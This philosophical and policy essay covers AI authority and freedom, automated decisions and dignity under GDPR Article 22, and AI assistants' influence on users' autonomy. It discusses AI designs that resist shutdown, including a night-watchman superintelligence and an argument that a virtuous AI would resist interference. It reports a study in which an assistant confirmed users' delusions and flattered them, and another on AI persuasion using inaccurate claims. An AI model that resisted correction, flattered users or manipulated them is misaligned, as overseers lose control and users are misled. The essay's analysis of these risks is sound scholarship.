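If freedom matters only for what it brings, a wise and benevolent ruler takes nothing valuable away. A ship's captain gives up some control to a harbour pilot who knows the rocks, and nobody thinks the captain is worse off for it. Similarly, on Raz's "service conception" of authority, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. If a superintelligent AI nearly always knew better, this view would seem to give it very wide authority.

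Other philosophers reject the republican idea of freedom altogether. *Digital Domination* (2025), which defends republican liberty as a way to think about AI, names Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer among those who prefer freedom as non-interference. They think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to prevent that person from acting. If there is one chance in a billion that a friendly AI will ever get in someone's way, that person is almost as free as if the AI did not exist. But even on this view, people would not be free to shut the AI down unless it let them.

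Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls the appeal to good outcomes the strongest case for government by AI, but argues that people could not tell whether the outcomes were good. People can judge a central bank by its record on inflation, but a far more capable AI could alter the conditions they would need for a comparison, and could anticipate and influence the measures they use to judge it. If they looked for better measures, the AI might be the only one able to say whether those captured what people care about.

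This is a good reason not to hand power to an AI merely because it seems to be doing well. But it does not show that people would lose anything by deferring to an AI that really was wise and good, as Sparrow and Luck suppose it is. Raz later gave part of an answer by limiting legitimate authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would want a pilot to steer their ship, but few would let an expert choose their husband or wife, even if the choice would be excellent. Deciding for themselves may also matter more to a country's citizens when they choose what kind of society they want.

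*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) treats the loss of human autonomy as an existential risk in itself, and mentions the old argument that there was no reason to free a happy slave. The argument is repellent, but it is hard to say how much that proves, because slave owners lied about how happy their slaves were, and readers who reject the argument may be reacting to that lie. Someone who imagines perfect contentment under a perfect master and still objects must think that running one's own life has value in itself. Many people do think so, and further argument is unlikely to persuade those who don't.

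### Which designs would satisfy Sparrow?

By Sparrow's reasoning, even a benevolent superintelligent AI would be a master unless people could contest its decisions and, in the last resort, remove it, or unless it were unable to act against their interests. Applying these conditions to the main proposals gives the following results.

| Design | Can people remove it? | Would it satisfy Sparrow's conditions? |
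| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI that only advises | Yes, if they can do without it | Only if people can check its advice |
| An AI that agrees to let people switch it off | Only while it agrees | No |
| An AI that cannot prevent people from switching it off | Whoever holds the switch can | Yes, if everyone shares control of the switch |
| A peacekeeping AI that the major powers can retire | Only those powers, by consensus | No |
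| A peacekeeping AI with provable limits and rules that citizens can amend | They can change what it does | Probably |

An AI that only gives advice seems harmless while people can still form an independent view and ignore it. Rost gives the example of a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, but not to let it determine the sentence. But if a superintelligent adviser had been right about everything for twenty years, an official who rejected its advice would look reckless. The adviser could also mislead people without their noticing, and Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference. Several independently built advisers would help if they did not all share the same faults.

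An off switch is the most obvious safeguard, but it matters why the switch works. An AI is "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown, and Rost describes several ways to achieve this. The AI might value being correctable, or might conclude that it should accept correction because people's trust helps it to govern well. Neither would satisfy Sparrow, since people could switch the AI off only because it was willing. It might instead be built so that it could not resist however clever it was, but nobody has demonstrated how to do that at this level of capability. The remaining option is to build an AI too weak to resist, which would mean giving up on one that exceeds people in everything. Even then, people might not dare to switch it off if hospitals and food supplies depended on it, as Weber's public depends on its officials.

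A switch also gives power to whoever holds it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people with a near-monopoly on obedient artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) could have far more power than any present technology provides, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with it. Everyone else may be worse off under a person who holds the switch than under a friendly AI that no one can switch off.

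The AI might also have grounds for complaint. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) starts from Aristotelian ethics, in which an intelligent being flourishes by pursuing complex projects of its own with confidence and self-respect. An AI that flourished in this way would resist arbitrary interference, so designers who make it comply with human authority may prevent it from flourishing. If an AI can have interests of this kind, which is very uncertain, human authority over it would make people its masters.

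Other proposals would have the AI protect people from one another and otherwise leave them alone. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Robert Nozick's idea of a minimal state to an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, and would leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail and then, if necessary, destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would resist being shut down except through procedures agreed in advance, and retiring it would probably take a consensus of the major powers. The work could also be divided between separate systems, so that one chooses an action, another checks that the rules allow it, and a third carries it out.

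This design comes closest to what Yudkowsky wants, because the AI does not compete with people. It could also free people from some human masters. Luck points out that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he describes. But the AI is still much like the slave master who never gives an order. A citizen of Poland might be glad of the protection but would have no say in whether it continued.

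The AI's task might also grow, and people might gradually vote away their self-government through a series of sensible decisions. Rost expects that legislatures would see how well such a system worked and vote to give it more to do, that it would exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards, and that complex problems would blur the limits of its authority.

*A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, describes a version for the settlement of space, in which each inhabited star system has an AI whose power nobody there can challenge. The AI would enforce property rights and stop people from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Legitimate authorities could change its policies, for example after a vote. Forethought acknowledges that the plan is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom,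 self-determination and privacy, and would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code.

Those guarantees are close to what Sparrow asks for. If the AI could do nothing outside the code, and the people living under it could amend the code, it would be more like the public, contestable rules that Sparks and Jayaram defend than like a master. The people would still need to confirm that the limits were real. Rost doubts that existing theory can explain what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than they are. But checking whether a superintelligence obeys a narrow rule, such as a ban on interfering with elections, may be easier than judging whether it governs well.

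## Does a decision made by a machine wrong the person it is about?

Ordinary software already helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Most objections to such systems are that they make mistakes or discriminate. But suppose two women with identical medical records apply for the same disability benefit. A program refuses the first and an official refuses the second. The program and the official are equally accurate, and both refusals are correct under the rules. If the first woman has a complaint that the second lacks, it can't be about accuracy or money.

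Critics of automated decisions give three reasons for thinking that a person refused by a program has been wronged: the program treated her as a set of data, nobody has to answer to her for the refusal, and a calculation replaced someone's judgement.

### A person as a sum of data

The title of *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) comes from a participant who objected that a system had ignored a man's actual ability and looked only at the odds. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) explain this kind of reaction with the philosopher Moshe Halbertal's three ways of violating someone's dignity. The first is to humiliate people, which includes taking away their control over how others represent them. The second is to treat them as exchangeable and merely a means, and the third is to make them superfluous by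 refusing what they have to contribute. Aizenberg and van den Hoven think opaque and biased algorithmic decisions humiliate people by leaving them helpless.

The program and the official used the same records. The woman whom the program refused might object that she did not choose those records and could not add to them, but that objection also applies to the official's decision. Officials put people into categories too, and a tired one with forty files to finish may consider little about an applicant beyond what the program uses.

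*A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), argues against giving people a general right to have a human decide about them. Huq points out that governments require seat belts and vaccinations based on evidence about whole populations, and that human judgement also relies on generalisations. An algorithm can take in a lot of detail about one person, while a human official may go by statistics.

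Huq accepts a narrower version of the complaint, using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, while out, guesses that the screen is blue, and a friend walks past and sees that it is. If both turn out to be wrong, the owner's mistake is unsurprising, but the friend's suggests a problem with her eyesight, because her belief, unlike his, was supposed to depend on what the screen was actually doing. Huq thinks that evidence like the owner's is good enough for predictions but not for punishing people for what they did, because a penalty deters only if it depends on how people behave. He adds that deterrence is the state's concern and so gives the individual no ground for objecting.

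That last step seems wrong. If the police fine a driver because people like her usually speed, she has a complaint of her own, since she could not have avoided the fine by driving slowly. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed made a similar distinction. They were more willing to accept a loan refusal when the applicant could have asked for less, and objected when the decision was based on someone's sex or birthplace. But their complaint was about the kind of evidence used, and it would apply equally to an official who reasoned that way.

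Even if programs and officials are equally accurate, their errors affect people differently. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) observes that a single human decision-maker reaches a limited number of people, whereas an automated system applies the same rules to everyone, so a small flaw can affect a large part of the population. A woman who gets a harsh official can hope for a kinder one next year, but if a fault in a program excludes her, she will meet it every time she applies. This is a good reason to provide a way around the program, but it doesn't show that the program treats her as an object.

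### Who answers for the refusal?

The second complaint fits Waldron's account of dignity, in which people are owed a hearing. An official can tell an applicant why he refused her, listen to her reply, change his mind, and take the blame if he was careless. A program may output a reason, but it cannot feel ashamed if the reason is bad, which is part of why Sparks and Jayaram were uneasy about automated sentencing.

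Huq doubts that human officials do much better. Police stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear thousands of cases, usually without explanation. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Huq also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose what the system should predict and which data it should learn from.

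Huq then argues that a machine may protect dignity better than an official does. Someone who goes before an official has to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who may dislike her. He mentions Woebot, a chatbot therapist that users found easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same about an automated interface. This is a strong point, because a woman can reasonably feel that filling in a form at home is more dignified than describing her incontinence across a desk.

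But she might still want to speak to somebody after a refusal, and Huq's account of reasons does not help her do that. The designers' reasons for choosing a general rule do not answer an objection she raises afterwards, such as that the file has mixed her up with a neighbour. Huq says that when the law fixes in advance which facts count, new facts are often irrelevant, as a driver's excuses are to a numerical speed limit. That is true of excuses, but a driver can still object that the camera photographed someone else's car.

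Huq also considers people who accept that a decision is correct but hope for mercy. He argues that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is discretionary. But someone with no right to a pardon may still have a right to ask for one, and asking is pointless if nobody has the power to grant it.

An official who refuses to explain a decision or listen to the applicant wrongs them as much as a program that gives no explanation. An agency that uses a program can also appoint someone with the time and authority to explain its decisions and reverse them. So the argument from answerability is an objection to decisions that no one will defend or reconsider, whether a person or a program made them. Automation makes such decisions easier to make, and it lets the staff say truthfully that they did not decide.

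### Weizenbaum on judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can, including the work of judges and psychiatrists. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed when some psychiatrists took it as a step towards automated therapy. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what a judge knows that people could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question itself obscene.

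Weizenbaum allowed that a computer might reach correct decisions in such matters, but thought it would do so on a basis no human being should accept. He argued that people learn what illness, shame or grief is like by having bodies and growing up among other people. In his view, a computer has no such history, so it can calculate what to do about a grieving person but cannot understand that person as another human being would. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do, from choosing, which takes judgement. McCarthy reviewed the book in the same year and found it moralistic and incoherent.

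Weizenbaum's argument fits some cases better than others. If the rules deny a benefit to anyone who can walk 200 metres, an official needs no experience of grief to apply them, and it is hard to see what is missing when a program does it. But a university might have to decide whether a student who failed her exams after her father's death deserves another chance. No one can look up the right answer and score the program and the dean against it, so the assumption that the two are equally accurate has no clear meaning, and accuracy can't settle which of them should decide.

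Huq comes close to this position. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, at least until someone finds a way "to settle morals by machine". He treats this as a technical limit, whereas Weizenbaum thought the limit would hold no matter what the technology could do. Huq was writing in 2020 about programs that predict one well-defined thing from past data. Language models can now read a hearing transcript and draft a reasoned ruling, so the technical limit rules out fewer decisions than it did then. Anyone who wants to keep ethical decisions for people therefore needs an argument more like Weizenbaum's.

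### Death by algorithm

The complaint is most serious for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong, even if the machines could comply with the laws of war. He and others used the phrase "death by algorithm" for the idea that such a weapon treats people only as targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states rule out using autonomous weapons against people, partly on ethical grounds.

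The roboticist Ronald Arkin took the other side, arguing that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that victims' dignity depends on whether a person or a machine directed the missile. Artillery crews seldom see the people they kill, and landmines kill without any human decision at the time. If Arkin is right and robots kill fewer civilians, most villagers near a battlefield would surely prefer the weapon less likely to kill their children, even if its use showed less respect for their dignity.

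Robert Sparrow thinks that respect for an enemy requires some relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies, but he concedes that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. This weakens the claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself, though conventions about respect can still matter a great deal, as they do in the treatment of the dead.

The better argument is about mercy. George Orwell recalled seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a lawful target, and a perfectly accurate weapon would have shot him. He would have lost the chance of mercy, and a count of unlawful deaths would not show that loss. Huq's reason for keeping people involved is more practical. A fully automated drone makes each strike cheaper,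 so there may be more strikes.

Neither point carries over easily to an application for a credit card. A refusal is seldom final, and a bank clerk may have no more power to make exceptions than the software has. Both carry over better to decisions such as whether to deport or imprison someone, because that person could lose almost everything and officials have traditionally been able to show leniency.

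### Biased officials and hurried reviewers

The usual reply to all three complaints is that human judgement is too poor to be worth preserving. Huq cites several studies in which overrides by probation officers and others generally made statistical predictions of reoffending less accurate. He also treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court let judges depart from the guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and nearly doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

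Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, respond that such arguments underrate the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. They may be right, but emotion can also make a decision unfair, as when a defendant gets a longer sentence because the judge dislikes him.

Huq argues mainly against adding a human reviewer to correct the machine's mistakes. His example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that this was troubling, but warns that undeserving applicants will appeal too, and reviewers cannot always tell the difference. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers reverse 30 of those but also grant 60 claims that the program had rightly refused, the number of wrong decisions rises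 from 50 to 80. Huq would therefore spend the money on testing and improving the system instead, and he proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one.

That example uses invented figures to show that the answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly refusing a disabled person does four times as much harm as wrongly paying someone, the review reduces total harm by 30%, even though it adds mistakes. Huq is right that wrongly granted claims also have victims. When a court releases a dangerous defendant, for example, the defendant may attack someone.

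He is less convincing about what Taylor herself is owed. He says what matters is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case, and he points out that criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict innocent people. But those courts also hear appeals, and they do not dismiss a prisoner's new evidence because their overall error rate is acceptable. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems. Both seem necessary, since an audit may show that a program is unfair to women but is unlikely to show that it has confused one woman with another.

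A human review may also be a formality. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to use a language model in disputes over unemployment benefits. The program reads the transcript and the documents, analyses the claim and recommends a ruling. A human referee then reviews the draft and signs it if they agree. The stated aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

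Five minutes is probably not long enough to read the transcript. The referee is formally responsible for the ruling and could be disciplined for a bad one, but may have no reasons of their own to give if the claimant asks. People also tend to rely on automated advice instead of looking for information themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. When Huq wrote, he saw no strong evidence of this bias with machine learning in particular. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that required human oversight. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, so the oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate.

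The claimant in Nevada might be better off with an openly automated first ruling followed by a proper hearing for anyone who asked for one. Referees would then spend their three hours on the people who disputed the result.

### What people object to in experiments

Binns and colleagues tested whether people share the philosophers' complaints by interviewing 19 people in a British city about 15 fictional cases, including loans, promotions, insurance and frozen bank accounts. One said sarcastically that an automated rejection really makes an employee feel valued. Others complained that there was no room to negotiate, and one called the computer rude. But another found it hard to say whether the process was fair, because a computer only does what someone tells it to do.

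They then ran two online studies to see whether explanations helped. In the first, 325 people each read 12 cases with one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference. In the second, 65 people saw four styles side by side for the same decision. These participants rated the process as less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer than when it described what would have had to be different for the applicant to succeed.

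These results provide little evidence about whether machines are worse than people, because every decision was automated and unfavourable, with no human decisions for comparison. Binns and colleagues also dropped some standard questions about respectful treatment because participants found them hard to apply to a computer. The online ratings therefore measure fairness, and the evidence about dignity comes from the 19 interviews.

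David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon (2020) compared how people reacted to the same personnel decisions when told that either an algorithm or a person had made them. They ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants and another with 1,654 people in a real organisation. People thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair, mainly because they expected it to leave out whatever it could not turn into numbers. The complaint about being reduced to data is therefore common, and people can make it even when the decision is identical. But it rests partly on a belief about how algorithms work, and that part might fade if people learned that a system did consider their circumstances.

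Sarah Bankins and colleagues (2022) also varied the outcome, asking participants to imagine good or bad decisions made by a manager or an AI in six areas of personnel management. Participants generally felt that humans treated them with more respect than the AI did, and that favourable decisions were more respectful than unfavourable ones. On some measures, they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human. A companion study by Paul Formosa and colleagues (2022) used the same design for medical decisions. Participants' sense of respect depended more on who decided when the decision was a diagnosis, and more on what the patient got when it was the allocation of scarce treatment. They regarded the AI as dehumanising.

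People can mind that a machine made a decision about them even when they get what they wanted. In ten studies of consumers, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that applicants were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, while who decided made less difference to applicants who were rejected. People seem to take an acceptance as a compliment only if someone meant it as one. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found something similar with sympathy. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people rated the same AI-written replies to their troubles as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

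So people still object to a machine deciding even when the outcome is equal or favourable, although many would put up with an AI to get a better result. Someone whose bank accepts them by algorithm may be disappointed to miss the compliment of a person's approval, but the bank has hardly wronged them. Most of these studies also used imagined decisions, and people who really need the money may care more or less about who decided.

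Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) came closest to separating the three complaints. They found that people thought a human judge was fairer than an AI judge, but the gap shrank, and perhaps disappeared, when the AI held a hearing and gave a ruling people could understand. This suggests that much of what people want is to put their case and get an answer they can understand. If being judged by a machine were itself the indignity, a hearing before one should not have helped much.

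Attitudes may also change. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese suggests that the public may in time demand decisions by AI. Huq thinks today's preference for human decisions might turn out to be little more than aesthetic, and that the next generation could find automated decisions ordinary. That would weaken any argument based on hurt feelings but not the argument about answerability, because people can still be owed an appeal after they get used to having no one to appeal to.

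### From the object formula to Article 22

European law had a version of the first complaint before the technology existed. The German constitution of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig proposed what became known as the object formula, which says that the state violates dignity when it degrades a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted it. In a 1969 case about a compulsory household survey, the court allowed the survey but said the state may not register and catalogue people in their entire personality, as if they were things to be inventoried. A year later it warned that the formula only indicates a direction, since everyone is often an object of the law in some sense.

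The court's best-known use of the object formula came in 2006, when it struck down a new power that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that the hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The court held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as objects and depriving them of their rights in order to save others. A human minister would have made that decision after careful thought, so human judgement is not enough to satisfy the formula. A machine that correctly refuses someone a benefit does not obviously violate it.

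The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is more specific. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

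The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities say the employee's involvement must be meaningful, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* criticises the law for giving no guidance on judging the quality of a human review. Huq adds that every algorithm involves people, since people design it. He thinks the article makes sense only if it requires a person to step in after the system has classified someone.

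In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed a loophole in the rules on automated decisions. A German woman had been refused a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, which would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that this view would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. Such an arrangement would fit what Arendt called rule by Nobody. To close the gap, the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

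In February 2025 the court ruled on what counts as an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in intelligible form, which of her data the check had used and how. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Participants in the second online study by Binns and colleagues thought a similar kind of explanation fairer. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

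In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The new text would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Organisations could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

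The member states seem to have been unwilling to accept the changes to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text discussed in the Council, where the national governments negotiate, appeared to drop them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A law firm's summary, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), lists the main changes to the GDPR without mentioning Article 22, which suggests, but does not prove, that the governments have left the article unchanged. In late November the Council was still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position before negotiations could begin.

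The Commission's version would have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. It would mainly have weakened the presumption that a machine should not decide alone, which draws on the idea that automated decisions treat people as objects. The case for that presumption is weaker than the case for those rights, at least for routine decisions under clear rules. But a right to contest depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong and having the energy, time and money to pursue it, and someone who has just lost a benefit may lack both time and money.

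## Do AI assistants weaken their users' autonomy?

Article 22 concerns decisions that an organisation makes about someone. It does not protect a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband and then follows its advice, because nobody imposed the decision on her. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly influence people who come to them for help. Whether this influence weakens people's autonomy depends on how it works and on what they delegate to the assistant.

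### Influence and delegation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion, which offers reasons to weigh, and coercion, which takes away options, are both done openly. Deception is one kind of manipulation, and secretly playing on guilt or desire is another. Nudges, which steer people by changing how they encounter a choice, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label gives shoppers information to think about, whereas a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level relies on diners not noticing. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria plausibly manipulative but accept that the benefit might justify it.

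Susser and colleagues were mainly worried about advertisers and political campaigns, which can infer people's weaknesses from their online behaviour. An assistant has less to infer, because people tell it about their fears and their marriages. But the definition requires intent, so it doesn't fit assistants well. If a company trains an assistant on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly, the assistant may mislead a lonely man with flattery even though nobody planned to exploit his loneliness. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects instead that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology undermines people's autonomy.

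Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that handing over a decision can also be an exercise of autonomy. A man who lets an assistant choose his washing machine has decided that the choice isn't worth his time. He knows what he wants from the machine, and he can overrule the assistant. If he asks the assistant whether he loves his girlfriend, he is handing over a judgement that only he can make. Most requests fall between these two, and an observer may find it hard to tell which one a given request resembles.

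### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) was the first large-scale attempt to measure this. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study covered about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

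A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They distinguished three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** in a mild case the assistant lets a small factual error pass, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
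- **Value judgement distortion:** this ranges from occasionally asking the assistant's opinion on a moral question to leaving moral judgement to it systematically.
- **Action distortion:** this ranges from asking "should I send this now?" to handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those from none to severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

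| Kind of potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Action distortion is the most common kind at the two lower severity levels and the least common at the highest. This may be partly because a severe rating applies only when someone hands over decisions in several areas of life, which will rarely be visible in one conversation.

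Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Potential was also higher when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis.

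In some of the severe cases, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote users' messages throughout a courtship, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying, and users apparently sent the messages as written. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realized. They found users adopting distorted beliefs, often with signs of acting on them, in 0.048% of conversations, and actions that did not fit the user's values in 0.018%. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

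Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push these people to give up their agency. In its account, they did so voluntarily, by asking what to do and accepting Claude's answers. This describes the courtships fairly well but is less convincing about the delusions. A man who asks "am I crazy?" wants someone to check his beliefs. If the assistant simply agrees with them, he has not received the help he asked for, and he never chose to give up his grip on reality.

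### Approval and change over time

Users can give Claude's answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant respects their autonomy, and training an assistant only to earn good ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the model didn't favour such answers much, but it didn't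 reliably discourage them either.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations over time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so people discussing personal matters more often cannot fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharpest rise, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to them, partly because it was gradual. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models could also produce such a trend by reducing complaints about simple mistakes, which would make other conversations a larger share of the sample.

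### What the rates can support

The study covers one company's product, and other assistants may attract different users and answer them differently. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether someone comes to depend more on Claude over time. And it doesn't compare these conversations with what people would have done otherwise, such as talking to a friend. Many friends will also call someone's boyfriend a narcissist after hearing one side of the story.

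The accuracy of the ratings is a bigger worry. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with human ones for 50 conversations. The two matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but the second is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion represents about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one conversation in a hundred, errors could account for the entire figure, and a check on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. The rates could also be too low. In a separate test, the first model discarded about 12% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe, and people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant.

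With those doubts in mind, it is still worth seeing what such a small rate could amount to. Sharma and colleagues assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion

Over a year, that would be nearly 28 million conversations, but the number of people affected depends on how often each person had one. If the same users had one every day, there would be 76,000 people in deep trouble. If nobody had more than one a year, nearly 28 million people would each have received one very bad answer. The first group may have lost much of their ability to run their own lives, while most of the second probably have not. The study can't distinguish between these cases, although the difference matters more for autonomy than the total does.

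### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive an AI is when instructed to change people's minds. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of humans.

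The AI seems to have won by writing more, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

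Susser and colleagues' definition counts openly giving reasons as persuasion, not manipulation. But persuasion respects people's judgement because they can evaluate the reasons, and nobody can evaluate 37 claims in 15 minutes. Humans were also more persuasive when they made more claims, so the AI was exploiting an old weakness more effectively, and it needed no information about the particular person to do so.

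The effects were large at first but mostly didn't last. In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or give to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7p. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had any detectable effect on a new donation. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people resurveyed five to ten months later. A single conversation therefore doesn't give an assistant lasting control over what someone thinks, but people talk to assistants repeatedly, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repetition would make the effects last.

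### Do people lose skills or motivation?

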